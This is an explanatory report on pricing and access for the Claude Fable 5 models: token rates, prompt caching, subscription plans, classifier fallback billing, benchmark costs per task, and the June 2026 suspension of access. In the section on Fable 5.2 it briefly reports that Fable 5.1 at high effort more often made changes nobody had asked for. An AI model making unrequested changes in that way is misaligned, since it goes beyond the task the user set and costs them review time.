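# Claude Fable 5: pricing, the free access window and cloud availability

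## What is Claude Fable 5, and how is access to it sold?

Claude Fable 5 is a large language model that the American company Anthropic released on June 9, 2026. It takes in text and images and produces text. At launch, Anthropic described it as more capable than any model it had previously made generally available, with the biggest lead on long, complex tasks such as reworking large programs. Anthropic priced it at $10 per million tokens of input and $50 per million tokens of output. A token is a fragment of text that averages a little over half an English word. People with a paid monthly subscription could use Fable 5 at no extra cost through June 22, after which they were also to pay by the token. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2, the current version in December 2026, costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's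 *Claude Fable 5.2*.

### Fable, Mythos and Opus

Anthropic sells its Claude models in tiers that rise in price and capability from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus. In April 2026 it added a tier above Opus, called Mythos-class. The first model in that tier, Claude Mythos Preview, went only to a limited group of organisations that defend computer networks or maintain critical software, under Project Glasswing. Anthropic thought the model was too good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities to sell to everybody. *Anthropic is releasing a public version of its Mythos AI model* (Cabili, 2026) lists JPMorgan Chase, Apple and Microsoft among the partners and gives the model's price as $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

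Fable 5 was the first Mythos-class model on general sale. On the same day, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 with some of the safeguards removed, and it has the same price per token. Fable 5 customers therefore get the model's full capabilities except in a few fields.

Those fields are cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using one model's outputs to train a competing model). Separate AI systems called classifiers check requests for signs of misuse in these fields. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user sees a notice. Opus 4.8, which costs half as much as Fable 5, was Anthropic's strongest generally available model until that day.

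In Anthropic's early data, this fallback happened in fewer than 5% of sessions across all users, but the rate must have varied with the kind of work they did. Anthropic had set the classifiers to catch most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, so a biochemist must have been switched to Opus 4.8 far more often than a web developer. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, conceded in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (Nolan, 2026) that the safeguards might block some benign requests at first.

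Businesses that build Fable 5 into their own software use the API, which lets one program call another. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, when Fable 5 refuses a request, the API returns a refusal, and another Claude model takes over only if the customer has arranged for it. Anthropic doesn't charge for a request that Fable 5 refuses before producing any output.

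### Tokens and the context window

A language model works on tokens, which can be whole words, pieces of words or single characters. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives about 3.5 English characters per token, and a common rule of thumb is three quarters of a word. Both figures are too generous for Fable 5. With Opus 4.7, an earlier model, Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, and it cuts more finely. A million tokens now hold roughly 555,000 words, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), where they used to hold about 750,000. The same document thus comes to about 35% more tokens than it did on older Claude models. (This makes no difference to a comparison with Opus 4.8, which came after the change too.)

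Input is everything the customer sends: the question, any attached documents, the instructions and the earlier part of the conversation. Output is everything the model generates, including the reasoning it does before it answers. Customers can adjust how much Fable 5 reasons but cannot switch reasoning off. The API never returns the raw reasoning, only a summary or nothing, so customers pay for some output they can't read.

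The context window is the most text the model can consider at once, including its own answer. Fable 5 has a window of one million tokens and can produce up to 128,000 tokens of output, or about 71,000 words, in a single request. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, subscribers get 500,000 tokens in ordinary chat and the full million in the company's tools for programming (Claude Code) and office work (Claude Cowork).

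Suppose a lawyer sends Fable 5 an 11,000-word contract through the API and asks which clauses let the other side withdraw. The contract and the question come to about 20,000 tokens of input, 2% of the context window. The model uses 3,000 tokens for reasoning and 1,000 for an answer of about 550 words. At list price, the input costs 20 cents and the 4,000 tokens of output also cost 20 cents, although the output is a fifth as long.

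Suppose the lawyer asks a follow-up question. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the software sends the whole conversation again. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that the earlier answer and reasoning now count as input too. The second request therefore starts at about 24,000 tokens, or 24 cents, before the model generates anything. This makes long conversations expensive even when each new question is short, though a customer can cut the cost of resending text by having Anthropic store it.

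### Flat-rate and metered access

In June 2026 individuals could choose among four plans, which Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude plan* lists as free, Pro ($20 a month or $200 a year), Max 5x ($100 a month) and Max 20x ($200 a month). Max 5x and Max 20x allow 5 and 20 times as much use per session as Pro. The free plan did not include Fable 5 at launch, and in November 2026 Anthropic still listed no Fable model for that plan.

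Small organisations buy the Team plan, which charges for each member's seat. The November 2026 version of Anthropic's *What is the Team plan?* lists a standard seat at $25 a month and a premium seat at $125, or $20 and $100 with annual billing. A standard seat allows 1.25 times as much use per session as Pro, and a premium seat allows 6.25 times as much as Pro. Each member has a separate allowance and can't transfer the unused part to a colleague.

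Larger companies buy an Enterprise plan. Anthropic has two kinds, seat-based and consumption-based, and despite their names both charge a fee per seat. On a seat-based plan, the fee includes an amount of use, much as on Team. According to Anthropic's *What is the Enterprise plan?*, the fee on a consumption-based plan (which Anthropic's help pages call "usage-based") covers only the right to log in, and the company also pays API rates for every token. Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?* says that new customers can no longer sign up for the seat-based plan, and that existing ones move to the consumption-based plan at their next renewal. Any company that had recently become an Enterprise customer therefore paid for Fable 5 by the token from the first day and did not benefit from the free window.

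The API has no plan, and customers pay for tokens. Developers could also use Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where many companies already run their software and have billing accounts. Anthropic required traffic to be kept for 30 days for safety purposes, whichever route a customer used.

Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans charge a flat rate regardless of usage. Consumption-based Enterprise plans, the API and the cloud platforms charge by usage.

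### Usage limits and usage credits

A seller charging a flat rate can lose money on its heaviest users, because every token takes computing time to produce and subscribers have no reason to limit their use. At API prices, the $20 monthly Pro fee, spent entirely on output, would buy 400,000 Fable 5 tokens, or about 220,000 words including reasoning. An automated program can use far more than that in a month. API prices aren't Anthropic's costs, so these figures don't show at what point a Pro subscriber becomes unprofitable.

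Anthropic had run into the problem a year earlier. In July 2025 it announced weekly limits for Pro and Max (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Some subscribers were running Claude Code around the clock, and one had "consumed tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". If that means at least $20,000, it equals more than eight years of subscription fees. Anthropic expected the new limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers.

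Anthropic set the limits partly to control costs and partly to protect capacity. In an email to subscribers that VentureBeat quoted, it wrote that such round-the-clock use was "impacting system capacity for all". A company has a fixed number of chips at any given moment, so one customer's overnight job can slow down everyone else's work even if that customer is paying for it.

Most paid plans have two usage limits, one that resets every five hours and one that resets every week. How fast a subscriber reaches them depends on the model, the length of the conversation and the size of the files. Stronger models use up the allowance sooner. When Anthropic introduced the weekly limits, it told most Max 20x subscribers to expect 240 to 480 hours a week with Sonnet 4, its mid-range model at the time, and 24 to 40 hours with the stronger Opus 4.

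A subscriber who reaches a limit can wait for it to reset or continue with prepaid usage credits. Anthropic draws on these credits at API rates for any usage the subscription doesn't cover. When the limit resets, the subscription covers the work again. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* explains how to turn credits on, buy them and set an optional monthly cap. Anthropic does not normally refund unused credits, and they can be used only with a paid plan.

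Organisations have much the same arrangement, and the account owner controls spending. Team owners pay in advance, while seat-based Enterprise customers are billed at the end of the month, according to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for Team and seat-based Enterprise plans*. Consumption-based Enterprise customers don't need usage credits because their plans have no allowance to exceed.

Credits normally pay for usage beyond a plan's allowance. Under the launch terms for Fable 5, however, subscribers were to need credits for any use of the model from June 23. A Pro subscriber with a full weekly allowance available for Opus 4.8 would still have paid 40 cents for the lawyer's first question to Fable 5.

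### The terms at launch

Anthropic said it staged access because it expected demand to be very high and hard to predict. It opened the metered routes fully on June 9 with no end date. It promised subscribers that it would extend the included period if it had the capacity, and make Fable 5 a standard part of their plans again once it had enough. A government-ordered suspension and several extensions later changed these dates, so the table gives the terms as Anthropic announced them on June 9. The Team prices are from November 2026, and the token prices exclude discounts and surcharges.

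| Route | Basic price | Fable 5, June 9–22 | Fable 5 from June 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free plan | $0 | Not available | Not available |
| Pro | $20 a month or $200 a year | No extra cost | Usage credits |
| Max 5x, Max 20x | $100, $200 a month | No extra cost | Usage credits |
| Team | $25 or $125 per seat a month | No extra cost | Usage credits |
| Enterprise, seat-based | Flat fee per seat | No extra cost | Usage credits |
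| Enterprise, consumption-based | Seat fee for access only | API rates | API rates |
| Claude API | No subscription | $10 input, $50 output per million tokens | Same |
| Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds | No Claude subscription | Metered by the token | Same |

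## What did each token cost through the API?

The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Pricing* confirms that the API's base rates for Fable 5 were $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. Under the same price list, customers paid less for reusing text that Anthropic had stored and for work that could wait, and paid 10% more to keep processing inside the United States.

At the base rates, a request with 200,000 input tokens and 20,000 output tokens costs $3.00, with $2.00 for the input and $1.00 for the output. The input is about 111,000 words, the length of a long novel, and the output is about 11,000 words of reasoning and answer. The table gives the rates per million tokens, and the last column shows what this request costs without caching.

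| Processing | Input | Output | 5-minute cache write | 1-hour cache write | Cache read | Example request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $10 | $50 | $12.50 | $20 | $1 | $3.00 |
| US-only | $11 | $55 | $13.75 | $22 | $1.10 | $3.30 |
| Batch | $5 | $25 | $6.25 | $10 | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| Batch, US-only | $5.50 | $27.50 | $6.875 | $11 | $0.55 | $1.65 |

The June page lists the standard rates and the batch prices for input and output. The other rates follow from Anthropic's multipliers, and Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026), a rate card that took effect on August 31, lists the same numbers. Later versions of Fable had lower prices, first for cache reads and then for tokens, but Fable 5 cost the same at the end of August as in June.

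### Input and output

Output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, and their number is harder to predict. A developer can count the input tokens before sending a request, but the amount of reasoning in the output varies from one request to the next.

Customers can partly control this with an effort setting, which has five levels. In *Initial impressions of Claude Fable 5*, Willison (2026) ran the same short prompt once at each level, asking for code that draws a pelican on a bicycle. The prompt cost a fortieth of a cent. At the lowest level, Fable 5 produced 1,929 tokens and the request cost just under 10 cents. At the highest, it produced 14,430 tokens and the request cost 72 cents. The "medium" level used more tokens than "high", so the setting controls spending only loosely.

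A developer can also cap the length of the output. Even without a cap, a single request can produce at most 128,000 output tokens, which cost $6.40 at the base rate.

### Prompt caching

Prompt caching cuts the cost of resending a long conversation or a manual that a program uses all day. Anthropic stores the processed text for five minutes or an hour, and later requests that begin with the same text can reuse it.

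Writing text to the cache costs 1.25 times the input price for five minutes of storage and twice the input price for an hour. Reading it back costs a tenth of the input price.

If 180,000 of the 200,000 input tokens in the example are already in the cache, reading them costs 18 cents. The other 20,000 cost 20 cents, and the output still costs $1.00. The request comes to $1.38, less than half the original price.

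That figure excludes the earlier cache write. Storing the 180,000 tokens for five minutes costs $2.25, compared with $1.80 to send them without caching, so the first request costs $3.45 instead of $3.00. The two requests together cost $4.83 with caching and $6.00 without, so one reuse is enough to recover the extra cost.

Caching text for an hour saves money only if the text is reused at least twice. The lawyer in the earlier example sent a contract of about 20,000 tokens and then asked a follow-up question. If the lawyer takes twenty minutes to read the first answer, a five-minute cache will have expired. Storing the contract for an hour costs 40 cents, and the follow-up then costs 6 cents of input, or 46 cents in total. Without caching, the input for both questions costs 44 cents. The one-hour cache saves money only if the lawyer asks a third question within the hour.

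### Batch jobs, US-only processing and long context

In a batch job, the customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later. This suits work that isn't urgent, such as sorting old support tickets. Anthropic halves the price of both input and output for batch jobs, which brings the example request down to $1.50. The discount combines with caching, so the same request costs 69 cents in a batch if 180,000 of its input tokens are read from the cache.

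By default, Anthropic may process a request outside the United States. Customers whose contracts or regulations don't let them send data abroad can restrict a request to the United States by setting one parameter. Anthropic then multiplies every token price by 1.1, including the prices for cache writes and reads, which raises the cost of the example request to $3.30.

Anthropic charges the same rate per token for a 900,000-token request to Fable 5 as for a 9,000-token one. Filling the whole context window, with 872,000 tokens of input and the maximum 128,000 of output, would cost $15.12 at the base rates. The December 2026 version of Anthropic's *Pricing* does list a surcharge for long prompts on Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model released after Fable 5. Its input price rises from 10 to 50 cents per million tokens when a prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens.

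A few charges aren't based on tokens. Each web search costs one cent, and the search results also count as input. Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic hosts a long-running automated worker, costs 8 cents for each hour the worker runs. Large customers can negotiate volume discounts, so they may pay less than the listed prices.

### Comparison with other models in June 2026

The table gives list prices per million tokens and the cost of the same example request, again without caching or a batch discount.

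| Model | Input | Output | Example request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | $25 | $125 | $7.50 |
| Claude Fable 5 | $10 | $50 | $3.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, fast mode | $10 | $50 | $3.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | $5 | $30 | $1.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $5 | $25 | $1.50 |

Fable 5 costs 40% as much per token as Claude Mythos Preview and twice as much as Opus 4.8. These ratios hold for any mix of input and output tokens, because Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input on all three models. They match Anthropic's announcement of Fable 5 at "less than half the price of Claude Mythos Preview" and Willison's description of it as twice the price of recent Opus models.

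The comparison with Mythos Preview mattered to very few customers, though. Anthropic confirms the reported price of $25 and $125, but it offered the model at that price only to participants in Project Glasswing, who could move to Mythos 5 and pay 60% less per token. For everyone else, the relevant comparison was with Opus 4.8.

Fable 5 cost more than Opus 4.8, but it wasn't the most expensive model Anthropic had ever put on general sale. In June the company still listed Opus 4.1, an older model it was phasing out, at $15 for input and $75 for output.

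Opus 4.8 also had a fast mode, which cost the same as Fable 5. According to VentureBeat, fast mode produces tokens at about 2.5 times the normal speed, and Anthropic had just cut its price from the $30 and $150 it charged on Opus 4.7. For $3.00, a developer could therefore run the example request on Opus 4.8 in fast mode or on Fable 5, which was slower but more capable. Fable 5 had no fast mode in June.

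OpenAI listed GPT-5.5 at $5 for input and $30 for output. Fable 5 cost twice as much for input and two thirds more for output, so the percentage difference was smaller for work with a lot of output. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computing power for each answer, cost several times as much as GPT-5.5 and much more than Fable 5.

These comparisons assume that each model uses the same number of tokens, but token counts may differ for two reasons. First, a model may need more or less reasoning to finish a job, which affects the cost of long tasks. Second, models may use different tokenizers. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 share a tokenizer, so the same document costs exactly twice as much to send to Fable 5. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had the same prices as Opus 4.8 but used the older tokenizer, so the same text can cost up to 2.7 times as much to send to Fable 5 as to either of them.

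Mythos Preview probably uses the newer tokenizer too, because Anthropic counts one standard tool's description as 325 tokens on both Mythos Preview and models from Opus 4.7 onwards, but as 244 on earlier models. If it does, the 60% saving applies to the same text as well as to the same number of tokens. The comparison with GPT-5.5 is only approximate because OpenAI has its own tokenizer.

### Requests that Fable 5 blocked

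Fable 5's safety classifiers complicate billing, because Opus 4.8 may answer a request sent to Fable 5. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warned customers that refusal rates were "materially higher" than on previous Claude models.

API customers have to ask for the switch to Opus 4.8 in every request. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) warns developers that no setting turns it on for a whole account, and that features such as a "retry" button often build their own requests and can leave out the switch.

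Under the June rules in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a block was free only if it came before any output. If it came partway through an answer, the customer paid Fable 5 rates for the input and the output so far, even though Anthropic advised discarding the partial answer. In both cases, Anthropic charged Opus 4.8 rates for any tokens Opus 4.8 then used.

An early block therefore made the example request cheaper. The customer paid nothing for Fable 5 and $1.50 for Opus 4.8, assuming that Opus 4.8 used as many tokens. A late block could make it more expensive than an uninterrupted answer. If a classifier stepped in after 5,000 tokens of output, the customer owed $2.25 for the Fable 5 attempt. Opus 4.8 then started again from the beginning for another $1.50, which brought the total to $3.75. (When the software displays the answer as it arrives, Opus 4.8 continues from the partial text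 instead of starting again, which saves some of the output.)

Switching models also added a caching cost, which Anthropic refunded. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains that each model has a separate cache, so Opus 4.8 can't read text that a customer has stored for Fable 5. Suppose again that 180,000 tokens of the example request are in Fable 5's cache when an early block occurs. Storing them again for Opus 4.8 at $6.25 per million tokens would bring the cost of the retry to about $1.73. Anthropic instead charged the cache-read rate of 50 cents per million for those tokens, which cut the retry to 69 cents.

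Customers who used Anthropic's built-in fallback got this credit automatically. Those who wrote their own retry logic had to send back a code from the refusal within five minutes and leave the rest of the request unchanged. The credit covered only cached text, so customers who weren't using caching got no credit.

After one fallback, the API could send the rest of the conversation straight to Opus 4.8 for about an hour, so the customer didn't keep paying for attempts that a classifier was likely to block. Those requests cost half as much per token as requests to Fable 5. The built-in fallback didn't work for batch jobs, so customers had to resend any blocked requests themselves.

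By September 2026, Anthropic was charging for some previously free requests that its classifiers blocked before any output. The charge was meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It applied to blocks for biology, distillation and the development of frontier AI models, where Anthropic said false positives were rarest. Cybersecurity requests blocked before any output remained free. A biochemist whose harmless question triggered the biology classifier could now be charged for both the blocked request and the answer from Opus 4.8.

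## How much did a real task cost?

The cost of a task depends on the price per token and the number of tokens used, and with Fable 5 that number varied enormously. Some of the variation came from the effort setting, as with Willison's pelicans, but most came from agents, which are models that work through many steps with tools such as a file search or a program that runs tests. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, argues that cost per task, not cost per token, determines a model's pricing.

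### A 100-step agent

Suppose a developer asks Fable 5 to fix a bug in a large program. The first request contains 20,000 tokens of instructions and code. The model then takes 100 steps, such as reading a file or running a test. Each step adds 1,000 tokens to the conversation, half generated by the model and half returned by the tools.

The software has to send the whole conversation again at every step, so the input grows from 20,000 tokens at the first step to 119,000 at the hundredth. If the first step has *S* input tokens and each later step adds *g* more, the total input over *n* steps is *nS* + *gn*(*n* − 1)/2. Here that is 2 million plus 4.95 million, or 6.95 million tokens, even though the conversation contains only about 120,000 tokens of distinct text.

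Without caching, that input costs $69.50. The table shows the saving from five-minute caching, at Anthropic's rates of $12.50 per million tokens to write and $1 to read:

| | Tokens | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input read from the cache | 6,831,000 | $68.31 | $6.83 |
| Input that is new at each step | 119,000 | $1.19 | $1.49 |
| Output | 50,000 | $2.50 | $2.50 |
| Total | | $72.00 | $10.82 |

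Caching cuts the bill by 85%, as long as each step comes within five minutes of the previous one. Even with caching, rereading earlier text makes up 63% of the cost.

The formula has a squared term, so the cost grows faster than the number of steps. With caching, one 200-step job costs $31.42, while two separate 100-step jobs cost $21.64 in total. A developer who starts a fresh conversation halfway through saves nearly $10, if the second half of the work doesn't depend on the first.

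Opus 4.8 would do the same 100 steps for $5.41. Fable 5 would cost about the same, $5.38, if it finished in 60 steps. It doesn't have to halve the number of steps because the ones it avoids are the last ones, when the conversation is longest and each step costs the most.

### What two developers used

Willison used Fable 5 for about five and a half hours on the day it came out. According to a program he used to track his usage, this would have cost $110.42 at API rates, but his $100-a-month Max plan covered it.

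One session accounted for $99.26. In it, Fable 5 gave Willison's agent software a feature that lets a tool pause and ask the user for approval, then reworked a library the software relies on. Willison said the result "feels like several days' worth of work".

That session used 78.2 million tokens, at an average of $1.27 per million. An average that low means at least 97% of the tokens were cache reads. At the full input price, the session would have cost at least $782. A very short session the same day cost more per token, at $5.68 per million, but only 15 cents in total because it used just 26,400 tokens.

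In *Two Meters*, a developer who blogs as paddo (2026) analyzed ten days of Claude Code transcripts. They contained 8,002 turns with Fable 5, which paddo priced at an average of 42 cents each, or about $3,400 in total. Cache reads made up 67% of the cost, cache writes about 20% and output 12%.

These shares are close to those in the 100-step example, but each turn cost about four times as much. The cache reads imply that the model reread roughly 280,000 tokens per turn, compared with 68,000 in the example. Both accounts come from heavy users of coding agents. Someone who asks short questions in a chat would see a very different mix, with output as the largest cost or close to it, and output was almost the entire cost of the pelicans.

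### Was Fable 5 more token-efficient?

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5 was more token-efficient than past Claude models. As evidence it cited FrontierCode, a coding test from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. Fable 5 had the highest score of any leading model, even at medium effort, but that score doesn't show how many tokens it used. FrontierCode tests whether an agent's fix for a real open-source project is good enough to merge, and grades it partly on a rubric that the project's maintainers wrote, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*.

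Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, provides a more direct check. It ran Fable 5 at maximum effort on its Intelligence Index, a collection of ten tests. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*, the full run cost $9,940, against $4,970 for Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, and Fable 5 scored 5.7% higher. Since Fable 5 also costs exactly twice as much per token, the two models must have used about the same number of tokens. The comparison is approximate because the Fable 5 run fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks. These results show no sign that Fable 5 uses fewer tokens, though it did get more right with about the same number.

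Cursor (2026), which makes a code editor with built-in agents, published figures at each effort level. Its benchmark, CursorBench, consists of vague, many-file programming tasks from real sessions in the editor. Cursor works out the cost of each task from the model's list prices, caching included. These are some of the results from June:

| Model and effort | Score | Cost per task | Tokens per task | Steps per task |
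|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, max | 72.9% | $18.02 | 63,842 | 76 |
| Fable 5, high | 70.6% | $10.81 | 37,173 | 54 |
| Fable 5, low | 64.2% | $5.70 | 18,882 | 36 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 64.3% | $4.37 | 17,905 | 46 |
| Opus 4.8, max | 63.8% | $7.59 | 77,370 | 60 |
| Opus 4.8, high | 58.4% | $4.41 | 36,788 | 45 |
| Opus 4.8, low | 54.3% | $2.93 | 22,726 | 36 |

(The token column must leave out most of the input. If all 18,882 tokens for Fable 5 at low effort were output, they would cost only 94 cents.)

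Fable 5 at low effort did about as well as Opus 4.8 at maximum effort. It used a quarter of the tokens and 60% of the steps, and cost 25% less. By that comparison, Anthropic's claim is right.

However, both models default to high effort, and a customer who switched from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5 without changing the setting didn't get that saving. The two models used almost the same number of tokens, but Fable 5 took more steps and cost about 2.5 times as much. It also scored 12 points higher. Whether that improvement is worth $6.40 a task depends on how much a failure costs, and Cursor's averages don't include the time a programmer spends finding and fixing bad work.

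Cursor changed the tasks in July, and its *Spend less and ship more with your models* reports less favorable results for Fable 5. At low effort, Fable 5 again matched the score of Opus 4.8 at maximum effort with a quarter of the tokens, and it cost $4.46 against $5.77. At high effort, it used 30% more tokens than Opus 4.8 and cost 2.8 times as much. Fable 5 used more tokens than Opus 4.8 at four of the five effort levels, whereas in June it had used fewer at four of the five.

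Opus 4.8 remained cheaper for customers who would accept a lower score. At high effort or below, it cost less than Fable 5 did at any setting. In June, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Fable 5's low-effort score for less money. Composer 2.5 came within about a point of that score at 55 cents a task, but Cursor sells that model and chose the tasks.

The CursorBench figures also complicate paddo's conclusion that effort mostly affected Fable 5's output and so only a small part of the bill. Going from maximum to low effort saved $12.32 a task in June, but fewer output tokens can explain at most $2.25 of that. At low effort, Fable 5 also took less than half as many steps, so it reread its history far less often.

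### Fable 5.1 and Opus 5

Anthropic released Opus 5 in July at the same price per token as Opus 4.8. On the July CursorBench, Opus 5 at maximum effort nearly matched Fable 5's score at less than half the cost per task. It scored 70.0% for $8.23 a task, while Fable 5 scored 70.5% for $17.32. Cursor warns that differences as small as half a point may mean nothing.

Fable 5.1 followed at the start of September with cache reads at a quarter of the old price. Cognition's *Fable 5.1 in Devin and Why It's Cheaper than Opus 5* (2026) compares the models at medium effort on FrontierCode 1.1 Extended, the larger of that version's two task sets. An average task cost $5.84 with Fable 5, $3.51 with Opus 5 and $2.68 with Fable 5.1. Cognition broke down the last two figures, and also worked out what Fable 5.1 would have cost at the old cache price:

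| Model | Cache reads | Other input | Output | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | $0.77 | $0.84 | $1.07 | $2.68 |
| Fable 5.1 at the old cache price | $3.08 | $0.84 | $1.07 | $4.99 |
| Opus 5 | $2.31 | $0.54 | $0.66 | $3.51 |

Fable 5.1 read about 3 million cached tokens per task, compared with about 4.5 million for Opus 5. Despite being more efficient, it would have cost $1.48 more than Opus 5 at the old cache price, but the price cut made it cheaper. The cut also accounts for $2.31 of the $3.16 (54%) saving over Fable 5. The other 85 cents came from changes in how many tokens the model used.

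Cognition cut the cost further, to $1.43 a task, for nearly the same score with its product Devin Fusion. Devin Fusion uses expensive models to plan and review, and cheaper ones to do the work in between. Cognition sells Devin and designed the test, so it has an interest in that result.

Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5 on its index ($3.76 against $3.14), despite the cheaper cache. It ran both models at maximum effort, where Fable 5.1 produced about 1.7 times as much output as Fable 5. At the next level down, Fable 5.1 cost $2.72 a task and still scored higher than Fable 5 had at maximum. Fable 5.1 produced 11 times as many output tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest.

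Some of the extra output may be repeated text. paddo quotes a warning from Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.1 that, at the top effort levels, the model may draft much of a long document in its reasoning and then write it again in the answer. The customer pays the output price for both the draft and the answer. In paddo's own sessions, which did not always use those levels, Fable 5.1 averaged 26 cents a turn, 38% less than Fable 5.

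### Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5

Cost per task is even harder to guess from the price list with the current models. Fable 5.2 costs twice as much as Opus 5.5 for new input and output, but cache reads cost 20 cents per million tokens on both. The 100-step job would therefore cost only 54% more on Fable 5.2 ($4.56) than on Opus 5.5 ($2.96).

Cheaper cache reads also make it hard to judge how many fewer tokens a new model uses. Anthropic says typical workloads cost about 40% less on Opus 5.5 than on Opus 5, although the main token prices fell by only 20%. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, attributes the difference to lower token use. But for a coding agent, the new prices alone can explain a saving that large. Cognition's average Opus 5 task would fall from $3.51 to about $1.88 at Opus 5.5's rates, a 46% cut, even if it used the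 same number of tokens.

On FrontierCode 2.0, a later version of Cognition's test, Fable 5.2 cost less per task than Opus 5.5. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports from Anthropic's technical documentation that Fable 5.2 averaged $6.72 a task at high effort. Opus 5.5 needed maximum effort to get nearly the same score, and averaged $12.82.

Cursor got the opposite result on CursorBench 4.1, where Fable 5.2 scored 56.5% at high effort for $10.51 a task and Opus 5.5 scored 56.7% at extra-high effort for $6.54. Opus 5.5 was also cheaper at neighbouring scores. The two models used about the same number of tokens, so Fable 5.2 had no efficiency advantage to offset its higher price. Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most coding and knowledge work, which fits Cursor's result better than Anthropic's own. Google's Gemini 4 Neon was a better buy than either on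 CursorBench, scoring 63.7% at high effort, also for $6.54.

Fable 5.2 becomes very expensive at maximum effort. On FrontierCode 2.0 it cost $44.70 a task and scored lower than at the next setting down. Cognition had seen something similar with Fable 5.1, whose score peaked at medium effort. This was because at higher levels it more often made changes nobody had asked for, which the test penalises. On CursorBench, however, Fable 5.2 scored highest at maximum effort, with 61.3% at $48.11 a task. At low effort it scored 53.4% at $4.26 a task.

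## What did the free access window offer, and what became of it?

Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its paid subscriptions for fourteen days, from June 9 through June 22, 2026. Subscribers had it for a little over three days before the company switched it off for everyone in response to a US government order. It came back on July 1 with a tighter limit and a new end date, which Anthropic then moved twice. On July 20, the company made Fable 5 a standard part of its more expensive plans, while Pro subscribers and users with standard seats had to pay for it with usage credits.

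### The offer of June 9

The offer covered Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans. These plans were to switch to usage credits on June 23 unless Anthropic had the capacity to extend the offer. In the longer term, the company aimed to restore Fable 5 "as a standard part of subscription plans", but it gave no date.

"Free" meant included in a plan customers already paid for, and the offer didn't add any usage. Requests to Fable 5 counted against the same allowance as requests to other models, so subscribers gained the option to use that allowance on a more expensive model.

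The value of the free access varied a lot between users. Willison's usage on the first day would have cost more at API prices than a month's Max subscription. A Pro subscriber who asked ten questions like the lawyer's first one over the whole window, at 40 cents each, would have saved $4.

According to Fast Company Middle East's *Anthropic's new AI model is powerful, dazzling*, Fable 5 would "disappear from most people's budgets" in less than two weeks. Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, attributed the model's removal from subscriptions to limited capacity. He wrote that the company was "sprinting as hard as we can" to bring it back, but did not promise a date.

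### How fast Fable 5 used up an allowance

Fable 5 used up a subscriber's limits about twice as fast as Opus, according to *Claude Fable 5*, an unofficial guide to the model. That matches the ratio of the two models' API prices. Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan* gives no figure and says only that Fable models use up weekly limits "faster than other Claude models".

The rate per task was probably worse than that. If Anthropic's limits follow its token prices, a task from Cursor's June benchmark used about 2.5 times as much of a subscriber's allowance with Fable 5 as with Opus 4.8, at the default effort setting.

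Before Fable 5 existed, some Claude users were already complaining that they used up their weekly allowance in about two days, according to a column in the Standard-Examiner, a Utah newspaper. Some of them paid $100 or $200 a month. If they had been using Opus and switched to Fable 5 at the same pace, the allowance would have lasted about a day. These are anecdotes from heavy users, and nobody has published figures on how many subscribers hit a limit.

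Anthropic softened the effect for programmers by raising the weekly limit in Claude Code by 50% from May 13, according to its *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion*. The five-hour limit stayed the same, so a programmer could still reach it with plenty of the week's allowance left. People who used Claude in the chat apps or in Cowork got no increase.

### The suspension of June 12

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both models for all customers, while its other models kept working.

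Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company suspended access for all users because the government's order took effect immediately and it couldn't reliably check nationality in real time. Two press accounts get this wrong. Mehta (2026), in *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today*, wrote that the government had prevented users from other countries from reaching the model, and Sood (2026), in *Claude just delayed the Fable 5 paywall again*, wrote that the restrictions had limited access "in several countries".

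As Anthropic describes it, the order applied by citizenship rather than location, so it covered a French citizen working in Ohio but not an American living in Paris. In practice, both lost access to Fable 5 that evening.

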